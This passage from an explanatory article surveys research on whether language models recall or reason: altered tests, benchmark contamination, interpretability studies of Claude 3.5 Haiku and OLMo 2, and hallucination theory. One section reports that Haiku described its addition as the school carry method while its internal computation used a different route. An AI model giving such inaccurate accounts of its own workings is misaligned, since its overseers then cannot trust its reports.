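According to the paper's appendix, the random boards differed from the familiar ones in more than familiarity. Because the program placed pieces at random, the side to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check has few legal moves, so a model that overlooks the check will usually pick an illegal one. Positions with a check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. Unfamiliarity matters too, since even without a check GPT-4o made more illegal moves on random boards than in the intermediate set (51.7% against 32.7%). But the lowest rate on random boards without a check was 0.9%, which appears to be GPT-5's with moderate reasoning. That model seems to know the rules on unfamiliar boards and to have trouble mainly with checks.

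The quality of GPT-5's moves fell much further. Chess programs measure how much a bad move loses in hundredths of a pawn. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 12 of these per move in familiar positions, which is very good play, and about 299 on random boards, equivalent to giving away a knight or bishop every move. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that never made an illegal move, also had average losses that varied between the sets, from 4 to 54, so some positions were evidently harder for any player.

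Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written-out reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% on random boards, where it also needed about five times as many tokens. Their interpretation seems too strong, because even a system that had memorised nothing would gain less per token on harder problems. Reasoning also cut illegal moves on random boards from 65% to about 12%, which GPT-5 could hardly have done by recalling games, since there were none with those positions.

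### Blocking the remembered answer

For subjects without fixed rules, such as history or law, researchers need another way to make a stored answer useless. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". Suppose the options for the capital of France are Paris, Rome, Madrid and Berlin. Once Paris is replaced, a model can't simply pick the word that goes with France and has to reject Rome, Madrid and Berlin.

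The study tested 16 models on two exams. One was MMLU, a public set of questions in 57 subjects. The other came from unpublished Spanish university entrance exams, so its questions were unlikely to be in any training text.

| Model | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, changed (%) | Unpublished exam, original (%) | Unpublished exam, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 68 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 77 | 41 |
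| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 89 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 84 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72 | 60 | 77 | 65 |
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 93 | 79 |

On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exam, whose questions they can hardly have memorised. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the MMLU drop as a sign that many answers came from memory. Contamination might explain the gap between the two figures, but most of the drop must have another cause.

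One possible explanation for the low scores is that models habitually avoid the new option, "None of the other answers", which exam writers often include but seldom make correct. GPT-3.5 got only 9% of the changed MMLU questions right. A model that merely lacked knowledge would get about 25% by guessing among the four options, so to do worse it has to avoid the new one.

Another possible explanation is that models compare options with each other instead of judging each one separately. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) took questions that models had answered wrongly and asked the models to mark every option that could be right. When a model marked several, the correct option was among them at least 79% of the time. A model that chooses the best-looking option will pick the least bad wrong answer if the right one is removed, even if it knows the subject.

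The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 70B and o3-mini, had the smallest drops on MMLU in English. DeepSeek made its 70B model by training a version of Meta's Llama on solutions written by the full-sized R1. It scored lower than the closely related Llama 3 70B on the original MMLU questions, but twice as high on the changed ones. Training on written-out solutions evidently taught it to check the options, without giving it more facts. The other models might have done better with instructions to reason step by step, which this test did not include.

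The team also tested professional translations, assuming a model was less likely to have memorised them. The preprint reports larger drops in the original language, but its average drops are slightly larger for the translations. In a summary of the journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the team calls the differences between languages minimal.

What should count as cheating is less clear with stories, since a reader is supposed to bring some knowledge to a scene. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024; final version March 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on tasks based on television series, films and novels. In one task, the models had to work out who was speaking in dialogue from series such as *Friends*, with the speakers' names removed. The researchers then replaced the characters' names throughout, changing Monica to Bojing, for example, which makes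 the original script harder to recall.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 46.2 percentage points, from 78.2% to 32.0%, though the paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 45.2%. The other two models lost about 30 points. When the answer to a question was in the passage itself, changing the names lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. The models could read an unfamiliar scene reasonably well, and mostly lost the ability to recognise a famous one. In the speaker task, it is hard to say how much of that recognition was illegitimate, because a person who has watched every season also identifies Monica from what they know about her.

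As a check, three people answered 100 questions with the original names and again with the new ones. Two had never watched the series, and their scores changed by less than three points. The third, who knew the series, scored 7.2 points lower with the new names. One person's result is barely evidence, but it is in the same direction as the models' results. The new names may also have done more than block recall. The replacements used for *Friends* match a list that the appendix describes as swapping the characters' genders, which could confuse any reader.

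### Test questions in the training text

A more specific worry is contamination, where a model has trained on the questions of a benchmark (a standard test used to compare models). Its score may then be a poor measure of how well it handles new questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used three methods to look for signs of contamination in the MMLU benchmark.

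They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions searched were flagged. A question that is online is not necessarily in a model's training text, let alone memorised.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions. Some versions used different words, and others referred to people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with new words and to 54.5% with indirect references. GPT-4o itself improved from 58.8% to 67.7% on the reworded questions, perhaps because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, which suggests a technical problem. Indirect references also add a step, because the model has to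 work out who or what the question is about, so the seven-point drop is closer to an upper limit on the effect of familiar wording than to an estimate of it.

For the third method, the researchers hid one of the wrong options and asked the model to write it out. On average, models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of memorisation, because a wrong answer can be almost anything (though if the other options are 2, 4 and 8, 6 is a decent guess). The researchers also hid a word in the question, and the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. That is much weaker evidence, since people often fill gaps in sentences. The headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, combines these tests with a looser one that accepted partial matches. The researchers also estimate that contamination raised scores by three to five points, but they calculated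 this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it.

The evidence for other suspected cases of contamination has turned out to be weaker than expected. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made gradually larger changes to the inputs of eight models for computer code, and used the sharpest fall in performance from one step to the next as a score. Memorised text tends to produce a sudden fall. GPT-4o's performance fell abruptly when they altered a Shakespeare poem, but only gradually when they altered a recent BBC text. Of 19 sets of coding problems, two that researchers had widely suspected of leaking into training data had low scores. Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, scored 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other bug-fixing tests, and a collection of security fixes scored below 0.1. But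 a low score doesn't prove skill, because the performance of a model that already fails on the original problem can't fall much further.

### Problems that no one had published

The most direct way to rule out recall is to use a problem whose answer isn't in the training text. For FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, mathematicians wrote new problems, most of which Epoch keeps unpublished. The hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems.

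*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version that Epoch published in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This version has 43 problems at Tier 4. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The model then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

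A model that has only stored answers can't do this. Nor can one that has stored solution patterns for standard exercises, unless research problems are much more standard than mathematicians believe. There are still reasons for caution. The early 5% and the later 97.6% come from different versions of the test. A program checks only the final answer, so a model can be right without a sound argument. Epoch disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems and solutions. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but the problems being unpublished is a weaker guarantee against memorisation for an OpenAI model than for a competitor's.

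Open problems avoid this worry, because nobody has the answer. Pleiss and colleagues cite *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) among the evidence for generalisation. It describes a system in which a language model proposes computer programs, another program scores their output, and the best ones go back to the model for improvement. On 67 mathematical problems, the system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The credit belongs to the combination, because the language model supplied ideas, many of them bad, and the scoring program threw out the bad ones.

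ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, depends much less on knowledge. It consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. At its release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Pleiss and colleagues cite scores below 1% as a sign that models still struggle to generalise, but those scores were soon out of date. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's software for comparing models from different companies.

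On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different setup, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation reports both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The 37-point difference suggests that some of the earlier failures may have come from losing track of a long series of moves, not from an inability to work out a rule. The fast rise could also mean that companies have trained their models on similar puzzles. Such a model would have learned how to explore this kind of game, which would help with a new game of the same kind but perhaps less with an unfamiliar task of another kind.

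A model that solves a new problem can't have recalled the answer, but it may have recalled the methods. Astra may well have solved the FrontierMath problems by combining techniques from published papers. That still counts as reasoning by the definition used here, provided the steps would work for other particulars, and mathematicians solve most of their problems the same way. The altered tests show that memory and typical wording still influence models that can reason. For example, a model can solve a research problem and still turn "The cat sit" into "The cat sat". We can't tell from accuracy alone how much recall and reasoning each contributed to a particular answer, so other researchers look at what happens inside the network.

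## What happens inside a model when it recalls and when it reasons?

A language model can do part of its work before it writes anything. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes reasoning models that sometimes answer school word problems correctly even when researchers remove all the written reasoning. Such a model may have worked out the answer inside the network or memorised it during training. Altered questions can help distinguish these two possibilities, but researchers have to follow the computation itself to see which steps the model takes.

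### Finding a feature and testing it

A network turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. These numbers are the network's activity. Most individual units respond to many unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that match something a person can recognise. One feature might be active whenever a text is about Texas, and another when the next word should be a capital city. Researchers label a feature by reading passages where it is strongly active.

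Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's activity using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, and drew the result as a graph leading from the words of the prompt to the next token. The second network leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. It also copies the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without explaining them.

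A graph of this kind is therefore a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the team suppressed or strengthened a feature in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. Without this step, they couldn't tell whether the feature helped produce the answer or merely accompanied it.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of questions that require two facts, describes a way to put a number on such a test. The researchers run the model on the normal question, then run it again with random noise added to the subject of the question. Finally, they repeat the normal run, but replace the activity at one token and one layer with the activity from the noisy run:

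effect = p(right answer in the normal run) − p(right answer after the replacement)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5, and the activity at that point contributed a lot to the answer. If the probability stays at 0.8, that activity wasn't necessary for the answer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, without writing down the first step.

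In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that make the name of a capital more likely. Both sets of activated features raised the probability of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then tested the connections one at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that favour capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour capitals, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

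The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The team gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. A model that had only stored the whole sentence would have no Texas step to replace. The team also substituted features for places that are not US states, some of which had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

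The model had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the two-step path, and a single answer can draw on both. Each step is also recall, because nobody can derive that Dallas is in Texas. The reasoning consists of using the result of one lookup to choose the next.

Combining facts is much harder for a model when the facts are in its weights than when they are in the prompt. In their experiments on rote learning, Wu and colleagues tested questions that combined two facts. Accuracy was 14% without drilling, 36% after drilling the model on one of the two facts, and 95% with both facts in the prompt. More memorisation helped this kind of reasoning because a model can't combine facts it fails to retrieve.

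The Dallas case shows what Claude 3.5 Haiku can do, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two routes at once. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other route finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

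The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of single-digit sums, which many people also know by heart. But schools don't teach children to make a rough estimate and then correct its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method instead: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same two routes as before.

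Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learned to add and to explain addition. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, so its explanation imitates theirs. Training shaped how it adds without requiring it to describe the method. The graphs cover only part of the computation, so they can't rule out something like carrying as well. Still, the model's explanation leaves out the estimate, which the graph shows clearly.

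The entry for 6 and 9 was also active outside explicit sums, for example just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model was using a memorised sum as part of a calculation that the text didn't present as addition.

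The model can also use an intermediate result without giving it as its answer. When the model is given (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9. Other features respond to the multiplication still to come, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

### Weights that recitation needs and logic doesn't

Each feature graph covers a single prompt. Merullo and colleagues, at the research company Goodfire, instead looked for weights that matter for whole groups of tasks. The main language model they studied was OLMo 2 7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3.

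They ranked parts of the model's weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when someone nudges the weights a little. Calculating this exactly is impossible for a model of this size, so they used an approximation. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and split each table of weights into components, each of which connects one pattern of input to one pattern of output:

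curvature(i, j) ≈ λ_i × μ_j

Here μ_j measures how strongly the text activates input pattern j, and λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in output pattern i. A component gets a low score if text rarely activates it or if the predictions hardly depend on its output.

Components used for recitation tend to be at the bottom of this ranking because different memorised passages depend on different weights. For any one passage, small changes to certain weights are enough to ruin the recitation, so the curvature is high, but this nearly disappears in an average over a lot of text. Components used across many texts keep a fairly high average curvature.

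In three of the model's 32 layers, the team kept the highest-ranked components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. They chose these layers by testing which edits best suppressed recitation. To check that the effect wasn't limited to the passages used in this search, they also tested the model on a separate set of historical quotations. The original model completed 99.9% of these and the edited one 16.1%. After a competing method, which learns from examples of memorised text, the model still completed 60%. The team's edit moderately reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

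The edit barely affected logical reasoning, and the model kept 93–99% of its performance on questions about a text it had in front of it. It did worse when it had to supply the facts itself, especially rare ones. Its accuracy changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but it lost 78% of its original accuracy on companies and their chief executives. Common facts may survive the edit better because the model uses the weights behind them more often.

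Arithmetic declined even more than factual recall. Accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but stayed at about 26% on the computer science questions. The method can't distinguish memorised sums from specialised machinery for calculation, because both would use components with low average curvature. The addition features in Claude show how both explanations could be partly true. An entry that only handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 is memorised, but it is also a working part of a general method, and ordinary text would seldom need it. The two studies looked at different models, so they don't show whether OLMo 2 contains such entries.

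So the edit separates weights the model uses for many texts from those it uses for few, a division that only roughly matches the one between reasoning and memory.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

A much simpler division appears in Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. They gave each model two sets of questions, one that mainly requires reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and one that mainly requires recall, such as the capital of the USA. They recorded the activity h at the last token of each question, just before the answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

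r = average h for reasoning questions − average h for recall questions

The result is a direction in the space of the model's possible activity. Recall and reasoning questions fell on opposite sides of a boundary along this direction, in both English and Chinese, with programming tasks near the boundary. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question needed, and these ratings agreed closely with the questions' positions along the direction (rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral).

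To find out whether the direction affects the answers, the team added a multiple of it to the activity while the model was working:

new h = h + α × r

A positive α pushes the model towards the reasoning side, and a negative α pushes it towards the recall side. The researchers tuned α on separate questions, then pushed the model towards the side each question was supposed to belong to. The table shows accuracy before and after the push.

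| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall questions (%) | PopQA, recall (%) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning questions (%) | GSM8K, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

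The large gains are all on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When models had to write the answer themselves, accuracy rose by only about one to four points. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better handling of the answer format. OLMo 2, for example, started close to guessing level on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions.

In one of the team's examples, Llama 3 had to give the speed of a sound wave with four times the frequency of another. The speed doesn't depend on frequency, but the model reasoned that it would be a quarter of the original speed. After a push towards recall, it gave the right answer. This was one of 184 questions that the model had got wrong and whose position along the direction didn't match GPT-4o's rating. The push corrected 21% of them, but because the team had selected questions with wrong answers, any change could only raise the score.

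Hong and colleagues also pushed all four models away from reasoning on school word problems. Accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, than on GSM8K itself, and a slight push even improved the GSM8K scores. They take this as a sign that the models had memorised some of GSM8K. That may be right, but Długosz and colleagues found that the altered questions contain larger numbers, and any disturbance would reduce accuracy more on harder sums.

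A follow-up paper, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), raises a more basic doubt about what the direction represents. It repeated the separation on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 200 mathematics questions and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction sorted them with 99.75% accuracy, but a program that only counted which words occurred in the questions, without any language model, reached 96% because mathematics questions use different words from trivia questions. The direction may therefore partly reflect the question's topic or style, since a model can recognise a mathematics problem without solving it by reasoning.

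Nabi also compared this model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning. A direction still separated the two groups perfectly in the new version, but it had turned by about 63 degrees. This matters in practice because researchers had already begun to use a fixed direction to guide such training. However, Nabi compared only one pair of tiny models, and other differences in their training may account for some of the change. Hong and colleagues' finding that pushing a model along the direction changes its answers still stands, but "reasoning mode" and "memory mode" are stronger terms than this evidence justifies.

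### Wrong answers learned by heart

*Reason to Rote* tested whether a model that has memorised an answer skips the calculation, as it could if recall and reasoning were separate processes. The study trained small models from scratch on tasks with some deliberately wrong answers. In one task, a four-layer model learned 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers. For 5% of the sums, the training data gave an answer with every digit wrong, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. The model could reproduce these answers only by memorising them.

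Early in training, the model gave correct answers even to sums it had seen only with wrong answers. By the end, it had learned to reproduce nearly all of those wrong answers, while still solving new sums correctly.

The researchers then read out the model's provisional answer after each layer by applying the network's final step early. For sums with a memorised wrong answer, the first digit partway through the network matched the correct sum about half the time and the memorised answer only about 10% of the time. After the last layer, it matched the correct sum close to 0% of the time and the memorised answer close to 100%. The model was still calculating at least part of the correct sum before it replaced the result with the memorised one.

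A second task showed that the memorised answers also depended on working out the intermediate step. An eight-layer model learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. When the researchers removed the traces of Drew from the network's activity, memorised wrong answers became much less likely, even though the model could in principle have gone straight from the question to the wrong name. The effect on correct answers to new questions was larger still. Most of the parts of the network that produced correct answers also helped produce memorised ones.

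The addition model memorised wrong answers through small shifts in neurons that already took part in adding. No single entry in the network linked a sum to its wrong answer. This may be why a moderate number of false answers did little harm to the model's general method of adding.

These results are hard to reconcile with two entirely separate processes, but they don't contradict Merullo and colleagues as directly as they may seem to. The wrong sums are exceptions to a rule the model had already learned, so building on that rule was an easy way to store them. A model can't calculate a phone number or a line of poetry from a rule, so reciting one could well use weights that logic doesn't need, as the curvature study found in a model with 7 billion weights. The models in *Reason to Rote* were also far smaller and did only one task, and nobody has shown that a chatbot stores false answers from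 the web in the same way.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, approached the question by making models memorise more. They mixed 50 test questions from each of five benchmarks, with their answers, into the training text and kept 950 per benchmark out of it. They then combined the normal loss with a second one:

L = (1 − α) × L_normal + α × L_sharpened

The sharpened loss calculates token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, so it reacts more strongly when the right token isn't clearly more probable than the others. Raising α therefore pushes the model harder to reproduce its training text. Across six models, the smallest with 82 million weights, accuracy on the questions in the training text rose steadily with α. Between the lowest and highest α, it rose by about 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark, and bigger models gained more on average. (The paper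 calls its largest model OPT-27B, but Meta released no OPT model of that size, so this is probably the one with 2.7 billion weights.) Accuracy on the questions kept out of training barely changed.

A model can therefore memorise more without getting worse at new questions, but this doesn't show that it uses separate mechanisms for memorising and reasoning. The addition model in *Reason to Rote* also kept its accuracy on new sums, even though its mechanisms for the two overlapped heavily.

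### Which documents an answer depends on

Ruis and colleagues traced the replies of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, to influential training documents. For factual questions, these documents often contained the answer, but for mathematical questions they showed the method.

The direct way to measure the influence of a document is to remove it from the training text, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the result:

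influence ≈ g_reply · H⁻¹ · g_document

Here g_document is the change to the weights that would make the document more probable, and g_reply is the change that would make the model's reply more probable. If the two point in similar directions, training on the document helps to produce the reply. H is the curvature of the loss, which they approximated much as Merullo and colleagues did. To check the method, they used it in a smaller experiment to choose documents to remove from post-training data, then retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

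The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question, but tended to rely on the same documents across questions about the slope of a line. Documents that gave the formula for a slope, or a program to calculate it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. Computer code was prominent among the influential documents overall. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected from their share of the training text.

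To test whether the overlap came only from questions looking alike, Ruis and colleagues added similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning. Most of these didn't share influential documents. Some of the overlap between the reasoning questions seemed to come from the layout of the worked steps, so the models had learned what a solution looks like as well as how to carry it out.

The team searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the answers, though they consider this unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in a part of the sample that gave the result of at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but none of these documents were among the 500 most influential. The models had evidently trained on those results without relying on them much. The team also did not consider the influence of post-training,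 and they studied only three kinds of simple mathematics. The balance between recall and reasoning could be different in current reasoning models, which go through much more post-training.

If models learn procedures and facts from different documents, developers might be able to teach procedures separately. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained small networks on sequences that were generated by explicit algorithms and contained no facts about the world. Different algorithms strengthened different reasoning abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained larger models on such sequences before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and this first stage improved the later training. A model can therefore learn useful procedures before it knows any facts. The paper aimed to make knowledge and reasoning less entangled,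 but better results alone don't show that it succeeded, because learning procedures first could help even if later training mixes the two again.

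## Why do models sound knowledgeable when they do not know?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

When a model states something plausible but false as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. The model could instead abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. Nobody can work out a birthday by reasoning, so a model that can't recall one can rely only on imitation. It produces a date because people write a date in that position.

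### Learning to sound informed

People mostly write about things they know. Someone who doesn't know when a computer scientist was born rarely puts up a web page to say so, and a biographer who can't find the date leaves it out. In the training text, a date therefore nearly always follows the words "was born on", and a model learns to put one there whether or not it has stored the right one. The training text includes the biographer's finished sentence, but not the work of looking up the date.

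A tone is also easier to learn than a fact. Many documents show what an encyclopedia entry or a doctor's explanation sounds like, while a particular birthday may appear on a single page. Models can therefore sound like experts long before they have the experts' knowledge.

Imitation passes on writers' mistakes too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. The test has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. For example, many people would say that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Within the same family, larger models were generally less truthful, presumably because they were better at predicting what people write.

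Those results are now dated, as Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in model replies. An imitative falsehood is also a kind of recall, since the model repeats a claim that many people have made, whereas the three birthdays given for Kalai probably had no such source.

A model can also learn to sound informed by imitating another model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters judged about 70% of the resulting answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but on tests of factual knowledge, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters had mostly not noticed that the content was worse.

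Olmo 3 seems to contradict this, because imitating other models' worked solutions brought it to 66% on competition mathematics. The difference is probably in the examples. A worked solution shows steps that a model can reuse with other numbers. A confident answer about the length of one river shows that length and how such answers sound, but only the sound carries over to other rivers. Olmo was also larger and much better trained before it imitated those solutions.

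### Why a good predictor makes up dates

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof links the task of generating statements to the task of telling valid statements from errors.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and the other half are plausible errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test. You look up the probability it gives each statement and count the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of mistakes on this test sets a minimum for the errors in its own writing:

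error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly the model is calibrated.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. The model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls below it. The model therefore classifies all of them as errors. It is right about the wrong dates, which make up half of the test, and wrong about the true date, which makes up the other half. Its error rate in the test is 0.5, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks one of 365 dates at random is in fact wrong 99.7% of the time. (The example leaves out "I don't know", which would also be a valid reply.)

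The argument depends on δ being small, which requires statements above the threshold to make up about the same share of the model's output as of real text. If their share were too large or too small, the model could lower its loss by scaling all their probabilities down or up, and pretraining would normally find such a simple improvement. This requirement is weaker than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain.

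Kalai and colleagues claim only that models fresh from pretraining must hallucinate, because other systems can avoid errors. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, though it predicts text very badly, and a program with a database and a calculator could answer only what it can look up or compute. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements by OpenAI that suggest it did so for GPT-4. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards.

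Models can get a question wrong even when it contains all the information needed to answer it. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote out the letters one by one and correctly answered 1.

### Facts that occur only once

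An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), estimates how often a model should lack the fact it needs. It uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the facts that occur only once in a collection indicate how many others the collection has missed. If you collect 1,000 mentions of birthdays at random, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once, then about 20% of further mentions will be about people who aren't in the collection at all.

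For facts that follow no pattern, the 2025 version of the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once, and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, and δ is zero, the minimum hallucination rate is about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million, because the third term is still large at that size. So Kalai and colleagues' simpler statement, that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays in such a case, is an approximation for very large training sets.

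Feldman's argument about rare birds concerned the same long tail. He showed why a program should store examples that occur once, while this theorem estimates the errors on examples that never occurred. The theorem also explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong. Every capital appears many times, so s is near zero and the formula sets no minimum for errors.

But the theorem fits badly with the best-known hallucinations, which are invented books, articles and court cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers fined $5,000 for citing cases that didn't exist. Published works usually appear many times, in reference lists, on library pages and on their authors' websites. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument, that one would expect few inventions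 here. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Tests that reward a guess

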